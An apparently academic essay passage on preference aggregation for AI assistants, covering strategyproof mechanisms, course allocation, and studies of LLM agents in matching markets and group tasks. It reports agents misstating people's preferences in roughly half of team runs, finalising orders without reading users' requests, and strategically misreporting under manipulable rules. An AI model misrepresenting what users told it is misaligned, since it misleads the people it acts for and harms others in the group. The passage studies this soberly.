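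Labellers can still gain a little by misreporting, because the system must estimate their weights from a limited number of comparisons. The bound on what one labeller can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons she makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve this bound. The bound requires each labeller's comparisons to cover everything the system might learn to do, including behaviour that nobody wants.

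Taking the median of labellers' weights loses some information about how strongly people feel. If two labellers give a quality a weight of 1 and a third gives it −10, the average is −2.7 but the median is 1, so the system pursues something that one person hates and the others hardly care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss from using medians shrinks as the number of labellers grows. This can hold only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around the average. If a third of the population is at −10 and everyone else is at 1, adding labellers won't help.

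The method also assumes that the system can adjust each quality independently. This assumption fails for answers A and B, because the funnier answer is less accurate. Many real choices about what a language model should do probably involve similar trade-offs.

All these results are proofs. They tell us what labellers could gain by misreporting, but not how many would try.

### Course allocation with machine learning

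People can also mislead a system because they find it hard to state what they want. Students have a lot to report in *Course Match*, which the Wharton School and Columbia Business School use to assign courses. Each student can value every course from 0 to 100 and add or subtract up to 200 points for any pair of courses. The mechanism gives students roughly equal budgets of artificial money, finds prices at which demand approximately matches the number of seats, and gives each student the best schedule she can afford. It isn't fully strategyproof, but a student in a large market can gain very little by misreporting because she hardly affects the prices.

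Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested the mechanism in a laboratory before Wharton adopted it, using students who had their own preferences over 25 courses. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. On average, students gave values to only half the courses and adjusted about one of the 300 possible pairs. About 16% would have preferred another schedule, with a median difference in value of 13%.

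Budish and Kessler nevertheless concluded that students reported their preferences accurately enough to benefit from the mechanism. When students compared their schedules under *Course Match* and Wharton's previous bidding system, 42% preferred the *Course Match* schedule and 32% preferred the other.

Soumalias and colleagues propose correcting these mistakes with machine learning.

1. The student fills in the usual form.
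2. A machine-learning model, trained on her answers alone, estimates how much she values each possible schedule.
3. The system asks which of two schedules she prefers, updates the model in less than a second and chooses another pair. She can stop whenever she likes.
4. The mechanism assigns schedules using the models' estimates.

They tested the proposal on simulated students and calibrated the students' mistakes to Budish and Kessler's data. In the table, 100% is the average value students would get if the mechanism knew their full preferences.

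| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| *Course Match* without mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |
| *Course Match* with mistakes | 79.3% | 41.5% |
| With ten random comparisons added | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| With ten well-chosen comparisons added | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| With twenty well-chosen comparisons added | 90.2% | 55.1% |

Random comparisons helped little because the model could soon predict more than 90% of the answers. It predicted only 50% to 60% of the answers to the well-chosen comparisons, so each of those answers gave it more information.

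In this simulation, the average student lost about a fifth of the possible value because of mistakes. Real students may lose less, since the laboratory results aren't enough to determine exactly how mistakes spread across thousands of possible schedules. The method still helped when Soumalias and colleagues simulated mistakes that were about half as common and much less severe.

The benefit also depends on students comparing schedules more accurately than they fill in the form. This is plausible, because Hakimov and Khanna found that people chose well from short menus. But they also found that splitting a long ranking into three short ones didn't help. They list AI-guided elicitation among the simplifications that may restrict what people can express, though this is less of a concern here because students still fill in the whole form.

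Unlike a separate model for each student, a shared model could learn from students with similar tastes. But Soumalias and colleagues point out that with a shared model, one student's answers would affect the system's estimate of another's preferences, which might create new opportunities for manipulation. Students would also have a reason to wait until others had trained the model.

### Language models that submit a list

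A personal agent could spare its owner from having to work out whether it is safe to report preferences truthfully. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Yukihiro Hoshino, Ayato Kitadai and Nariaki Nishino tested how such agents behave, using the language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google in markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent received a preference list, an explanation of the mechanism and full information about everyone else's preferences and priorities, then submitted a ranking.

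Three of the five sets of preferences came from the Bonn experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, as did the instructions for deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version. This allows a fairly direct comparison with people under those two mechanisms. The table gives average rates for them from two of the three sets. The human figures for serial dictatorship come from other experiments with different instructions.

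| Mechanism | Strategyproof? | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The agents were more truthful than people under all three mechanisms. The agents were more truthful under deferred acceptance than under the manipulable version, while people in Bonn were more truthful under the manipulable version.

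Top trading cycles is strategyproof too, but the results depended on the model. Gemini's truthful rates were mostly between 70% and 90%, generally lower than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism. GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that agents may have misunderstood the more complicated procedures or reasoned about them too elaborately. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting at "none", so a model that works through the procedure first might report truthfully more often.

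Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often misreported, and those that did usually got a place at least as good as they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, misreports often backfired. The agents therefore seem able to exploit a simple rule but not always a complicated one.

Some agents named mechanisms and their dominant strategies, although the instructions contained neither. They may have been truthful because they recognised a textbook procedure. An agent that relies on recognition would help an applicant in a standard school match but might not in an unfamiliar mechanism. The wording of the task also mattered. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when Hoshino and colleagues described the market as a job market than when they described the same market as a match for high schools or nurseries.

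A bigger limitation is that the agents received their preferences as a finished list, so they could be truthful by repeating it, just as human subjects in school choice experiments can by copying their payment tables. A real agent first has to find out what its owner wants. Suppose an owner tells the agent her true ranking 70% of the time, and 95% of the time the agent passes on what it was told. The mechanism receives her true ranking only about 67% of the time, unless some of the agent's changes correct her mistakes.

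Agents reached stable assignments less often when they had to arrange matches among themselves. Under deferred acceptance, the assignment was stable in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When agents negotiated in random pairs, the figure never exceeded 60%. It was higher when applicants could choose whom to approach, but in most settings it was still lower than under deferred acceptance.

### One shared agent or one each

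Many everyday decisions have no formal mechanism, so personal agents have to negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent that serves everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios in which simulated users competed for something such as computing time or agreed on a shared booking.

The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the maximum possible, and the third shows how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

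| Task | One shared agent | One agent each, able to send messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

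A fourth task tested more directly whether the outcome reflected a person's preferences. Groups placed a food order or made a booking together, and one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did.

In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the request, but it had the message in view in only 47% to 67%. The final order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in view, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

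Agents also made claims about people that the agents' information didn't support, in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. If such a claim misstates what someone wants, it is a misreport even though the person told her own agent the truth. The percentages are uncertain because Opus 5 identified the unsupported claims, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against human raters' judgements. They also didn't establish that the claims caused the poor results.

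There was clearer evidence that reading messages too late was a problem. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed team episodes with a rule that no agent could complete an order while it had unread messages. Opus 5 agents fulfilled the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

Separate agents don't always do worse than a shared agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. The shared agent's rate was 84%, but that was with the original instructions, so the comparison favours the teams.

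The case for a shared agent also relies on honest users. In the computing task, the agents judged each job's importance from users' descriptions of its deadline and consequences. The simulated users described these accurately, but a real researcher competing for computing time could invent an earlier deadline. A shared agent that accepted it would give her more than her share, so its advantage over separate agents might be smaller with real people.

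### Would people be as honest with an AI?

Hoshino and colleagues describe an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and others in which 3,552 people played economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Players were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew they were playing against a language model than when they played against a person. People may therefore feel freer to exaggerate to an assistant than to a friend. But a user of a group assistant is competing with other people, not with the assistant, and she may care about treating them fairly. Some people may also be more candid with a machine, as survey respondents are when they answer sensitive questions without an interviewer.

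An experiment with induced preferences could test this by letting people explain their preferences to an agent and recording both what they told it and what it submitted. Any difference between a person's true preferences and what she told the agent would be her misreport, and any difference between what she told it and what it submitted would be the agent's. Neither Hoshino and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues could measure how accurately people instruct their agents, because they gave the agents written preferences or requests from simulated users.

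## Should AI assistants be designed for the worst case or for observed behaviour?

The designer of a group assistant must choose a rule for turning several people's stated preferences into one outcome. One option is to use only strategyproof rules, under which no user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Another is to pick the rule that works best given how people tend to behave, even if a clever user could sometimes exploit it. Economists have debated this choice for assigning places in schools and university courses, but there is very little evidence about assistants.

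For some tasks, the only strategyproof designs are unattractive. Suppose an assistant picks one restaurant for eight friends, who may rank the options in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof assistant would have to let one friend decide, limit the choice to two restaurants or use a lottery. Strategyproofness is easier to achieve when the assistant divides things such as desks or appointment slots among people who each care only about their own share.

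### The case for a guarantee

Under a strategyproof rule, nobody loses by being honest. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez recommended such rules to school districts partly for this reason, and Pathak and Sönmez added that these rules remove the advantage that people who strategize well have over people who don't.

But the guarantee is only that honesty does at least as well as any other report under the same rule. A person might do better under a different rule, as the average honest student in Cambridge apparently did. If an assistant lets one randomly chosen friend pick the restaurant, no one can gain by lying, but the assistant ignores what the other seven want. Defenders can reply that under a manipulable rule, an honest person's result depends on how many others are strategizing, which neither she nor the designer knows in advance.

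A designer who uses a strategyproof rule can also correctly advise users to say what they really want. Rees-Jones and Shorrer value this advice even though some people ignore it. The main objection is that users can't easily check whether it is right. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, the false claims about the early residency match and Google's ad auctions were apparently genuine mistakes, so an organiser's good faith doesn't guarantee that the advice is correct. Li recommends choosing rules that let people see for themselves that honesty is safe.

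A strategyproof rule's guarantee also holds when users learn or get coaching, because there is no trick that works. A designer might choose a manipulable rule because only 5% of her test users gamed it, but that share could rise after someone posts instructions online. Boston's parents' group spread such advice by email.

People can still follow bad advice, as they did in Guillen and Hing's experiment, and experience may not correct them. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* describes a 1987 study by John Kagel and colleagues in which subjects played 30 auctions in a row. In ascending auctions, the final price matched the price predicted for honest bidding 76% of the time. In sealed second-price auctions, it matched at most 20% of the time, and prices were still far off after 30 rounds. People therefore don't learn to be honest from the guarantee. Its advantage is that bad advice never benefits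 the person who follows it, whereas under a manipulable rule, others have a reason to copy a trick that works.

### The case for observed behaviour

People misreport their preferences even under strategyproof rules. In the main laboratory tests of deferred acceptance, about a quarter to three quarters of subjects did so. Freer and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't rely on strategyproofness to make people honest. Under all three mechanisms in their experiment, parents and students moved schools that seemed out of reach down their lists and moved popular schools up.

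This is a weaker argument against guarantees than it seems. Freer and colleagues still see a strong advantage in deferred acceptance, because most of these tactics made no difference there and none helped the people who used them. A designer who expects misreporting may therefore want a strategyproof rule to limit the harm it does.

A stronger argument is that guarantees can reduce efficiency. Harvard Business School allocates about 9,000 elective course places to some 900 students without one. In each round, a computer picks one course for each student from her ranking, then reverses the order of students for the next round. Students gain by ranking popular courses too high and unpopular ones too low, since an unpopular favourite will still have places in a later round.

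In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Budish and Cantillon (2010) compared the lists that students submitted for 2005–06 with their answers to an earlier survey, and argued that the survey answers were truthful. They also simulated a strategyproof alternative in which students take turns in random order, each choosing all ten courses at once.

| Rule and behaviour | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of courses received (best possible: 5.5) |
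|---|---|---|
| Harvard's rule, everyone honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Harvard's rule, students' actual lists | 60% | 8.35 |
| Strategyproof alternative, everyone honest | 47% | 8.94 |

Strategizing did a lot of harm, but the strategyproof rule would have done more harm. Under that rule, a student with a lucky draw takes her tenth choice before an unlucky student gets her first. In the published version, Budish and Cantillon (2012) also proposed a modified Harvard rule that reduces the harm from strategizing.

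Defenders of guarantees can object that Harvard's problem was unusually hard. When each person receives several things, essentially the only strategyproof and efficient rules are dictatorships, in which one person chooses everything before the next person chooses anything. School choice gives each child one place, and in New Haven the strategyproof rule performed better. But many assistants would face Harvard's problem. For example, an assistant that plans a household's chores for a month gives each person many tasks.

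Guaranteeing strategyproofness can leave everyone worse off, even when each person gets at most one thing. Suppose four colleagues share two desks. Olu and Pam prefer the one by the window, Raj and Sue prefer the one by the door, and all four would rather have either desk than none. Choosing in random order is strategyproof, and it gives Olu the window desk with probability 5/12 and the door desk with probability 1/12. If an assistant instead tossed a coin for each desk between the two people who prefer it, Olu would get the window desk half the time and never the door desk, and the other three would gain in the same way.

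But the coin toss isn't strategyproof. If three colleagues preferred the window, each would have a one in three chance of getting it and no chance of the other desk. One of them could raise her chance of getting a desk to one in two by claiming to prefer the door. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi, 2025) describes the trade-off between efficiency, honesty and basic fairness as stark even in the simplest allocation problems.

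Some manipulable rules may also be hard to exploit. Theorists including Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill have argued that people may not notice a profitable misreport unless it is obvious. Partly for this reason, Freer and colleagues tested efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance and rank minimizing on parents, and few of the parents found a profitable misreport.

Many more people hurt themselves by misreporting than gained from it, so a rule that is hard to exploit can still tempt people into harmful mistakes. Supporters of rank minimizing can point out that parents still got better schools on average under it. That advantage could disappear if more people found the misreports that work, and software might find them faster than parents do.

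### A break-even example with invented numbers

Suppose a designer scores two rules by the value they give the average user. The strategyproof rule yields 80 if everyone is honest, and 75 at the rate of misreporting she observes. The manipulable rule yields 100 if everyone is honest and

100 − 60s

if a share s of users strategize. The rules break even when 100 − 60s equals 75, so s is 25/60, or about 42%. If 20% of users strategize, the manipulable rule yields 88 and she should choose it, provided she cares only about the average and expects the share to stay there.

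To see who bears the loss, suppose strategizing always earns a user 20 points more than honesty. Honest users then get 100 − 80s points and strategic users get 120 − 80s.

| Share who strategize | Honest user | Strategic user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | – | 100 |
| 25% | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| 42% | 67 | 87 | 75 |
| 75% | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Almost 100% | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose also that a quarter of users misreport under the strategyproof rule. They get 60 each and honest users get 80, which gives the average of 75. Honest users are then better off under the strategyproof rule once more than 25% of people would strategize under the manipulable one, well before the two averages are equal. In this example, misreporting harms the people who do it under the strategyproof rule, but harms everyone else under the manipulable one.

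A software agent that works only for its owner would strategize under the manipulable rule, because that always earns her 20 points more. As more people use such agents, the share of people who strategize approaches 1 and the average falls to 40. People who have no agent, or whose agent passes on their wishes unchanged, lose the most and end up with 20. Even the owners of strategic agents get 60 points less than they would if everyone were honest, but none of them can gain by being honest alone. By preventing their owners' mistakes, agents could also raise the strategyproof rule's yield to 80, which would lower the break-even share to 33%.

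Strategizing needn't lower the average outcome proportionally, and under some rules skilled strategizing might raise it. Kapor and colleagues estimate that New Haven's old rule would have slightly outperformed deferred acceptance if families had known their true chances, so assistants that calculated those chances well could have improved the average outcome. At Harvard, by contrast, 82% of students submitted lists consistent with equilibrium play, and the harm was still large. A designer therefore has to measure how strategizing affects outcomes under her own rule.

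A designer can't assume that all agents will strategize, since the language models that Hoshino and colleagues tested seldom did so under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. But more capable agents may find profitable misreports that those models missed.

### Positions in between

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a weaker guarantee called strategyproofness in the large. Honesty only has to be approximately the best strategy in a large enough group, for someone who knows how other people tend to report but not exactly what they will report. The method behind *Course Match* meets this standard. The Boston mechanism doesn't, because a family that uses its first choice on a school it is unlikely to get can lose as much in a huge city as in a small town.

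Nguyen and colleagues consider this guarantee weak because, in a finite market, there may be almost no one who does best by being honest whatever the others do. They designed a course allocation rule that comes closer to full strategyproofness.

1. The rule rounds the overall pattern of reported preferences to a nearby point on a randomly placed grid.
2. It calculates prices from the rounded pattern.
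3. Each student gets the best schedule she can afford at those prices, with a budget that includes a random element.

A student can gain by misreporting only if her report moves the pattern to a different grid point, which becomes very unlikely as the market grows. A coarser grid makes this less likely but fits students' wishes less well. With a suitable grid, the probability that reporting honestly is best for every student, whatever the others report, approaches 100%.

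Another approach is to guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, but only for people with clear preferences. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) defines how clear they must be with a number r between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers anyone who values each option at no more than r times the next better one, with values measured from her worst option. With r at 0.8, it would cover Dee, who valued her three schools at 9, 1 and 0, but not Eli, who valued them at 6, 5 and 0, because 5 is more than 80% of 6. People who are nearly indifferent have the least to lose by giving up their favourite, so they are the most tempted to misreport.

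Guarantees that rely on large groups might suit an assistant that allocates a city's clinic appointments. They offer little to eight friends choosing a restaurant, since one friend's answer can easily determine the choice.

Obvious strategyproofness doesn't depend on the size of the group, and it is useful when people can't check what a computer is doing. In an auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. It made a series of falling offers to each station, which could quit at any point and stay on air. The software had to avoid interference among up to 3,000 stations linked by 2.7 million constraints, and few bidders could have verified its calculations. But any bidder could see that it should stay in the auction while the offer exceeded the value of its rights and quit once it didn't. Users can't verify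 a language model's calculations either, but they can recognise a safe choice if the assistant presents it in this way.

Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe a less demanding version of this idea, studied by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov, in which people repeatedly pick from a menu of available options instead of submitting a ranking. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles can both be run this way, although neither is obviously strategyproof in general. Experiments have found that people are more honest when deferred acceptance is run this way. An assistant could easily present such menus in a conversation.

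Li and Dworczak (2024) prove in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* that a confusing rule can beat the best simple one, however people resolve their confusion. In one of their examples, two people choose among three options, and the designer wants to help whichever of them does worse. The best obviously strategyproof rule lets one person decide. A more complicated rule that gives both people influence does better, even if they respond in the least helpful way the model allows.

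This is also a worst-case argument, but it guards against bad behaviour rather than bad incentives. It assumes that people avoid obviously inferior choices and that the designer knows how likely each set of preferences is. "Better" means better for the designer's goal, which in another of their examples is a trading platform's profit. That profit rises from 0.20 to 0.33 when the platform adds an offer that confuses one of the traders. A company that runs an assistant may be similarly tempted.

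Danz and colleagues want designers to test whether incentives lead real people to report honestly. For an assistant, the test should include users who have had time to learn, and people or agents the developer pays to find profitable misreports. Testing only first-time users would probably make a manipulable rule look safer than it is.

Warnings can also catch mistakes without changing the rule. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that the American match for genetic counselling has adopted a pop-up warning like the one in Israel's psychology match. An assistant could likewise ask a user to confirm a request that contradicts something she said earlier.

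A designer can also look for rules under which mistakes rarely change the outcome. Freer and colleagues say deferred acceptance has this property and is also strategyproof, and they think families need both. A rule can have one without the other. Under Harvard's strategyproof alternative, for example, a student who chose early and listed the wrong ten courses would get them.

### From school places to dinner plans

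Most of the evidence comes from people who ranked schools, jobs or cash prizes under fixed rules, often only once, whereas an assistant's users may make small requests every day, in ordinary language, alongside people they know.

Lower stakes reduce the harm from a misreport, but they also reduce the effort people put into reporting accurately. Halving the prizes in Colchester made no clear difference to students' honesty, but even the larger prizes were worth far less than a school place, so we can't infer much about how honesty differs between choosing a school and choosing a pizza. Still, a bad dinner matters little, so a manipulable rule that usually pleases everyone seems reasonable for choosing restaurants. It seems less suitable for urgent clinic appointments, where strangers compete and an honest patient could lose a great deal.

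Repetition gives users more chances to learn, but it can change the incentives. Suppose an assistant lets Tia and Uma take turns choosing a film, but gives the next turn to anyone who disliked the last one. On any single night, the person choosing should name her favourite. But Uma can win extra turns by saying she hated films she enjoyed, so the arrangement as a whole is manipulable. An assistant that kept no record of past evenings would avoid this problem, but it could disappoint the same person every week.

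A guarantee is harder to define in conversation, because strategyproofness is a property of a fixed rule that acts on a known set of possible reports. If a user writes that she "could maybe do sushi", a language model has to guess how much she would like it, and nobody can prove that a more dramatic message wouldn't get her a better result.

A developer can recover part of the guarantee by using the model only to turn the conversation into a ranking. The user corrects the ranking, and an ordinary strategyproof procedure chooses the outcome. The user then knows that she can't get a better outcome by submitting an inaccurate ranking, though this doesn't cover any influence she has on how the model reads other people's messages. She should also confirm the ranking before she sees the result, because the proof covers a single round of rankings and would no longer apply if she could keep revising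 hers while others reacted to her changes.

Ordinary strategyproofness only rules out gains by one person acting alone, but people who know each other can coordinate their reports. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* proves that if a rule is obviously strategyproof, there is also no way for a group to misreport together that makes every member better off. Some members could still gain while the others lose nothing, and friends may be willing to help each other in this way.

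Friends also misreport out of kindness. Suppose Vic and Wes both want pizza, but each asks for curry because he thinks the other wants it. Any sensible rule will give them curry, since both asked for it. The assistant could avoid this by privately asking each what he would choose if eating alone. But privacy also makes it easier to exaggerate, because a friend who claims to hate every restaurant but his favourite no longer has to say so in front of the others.
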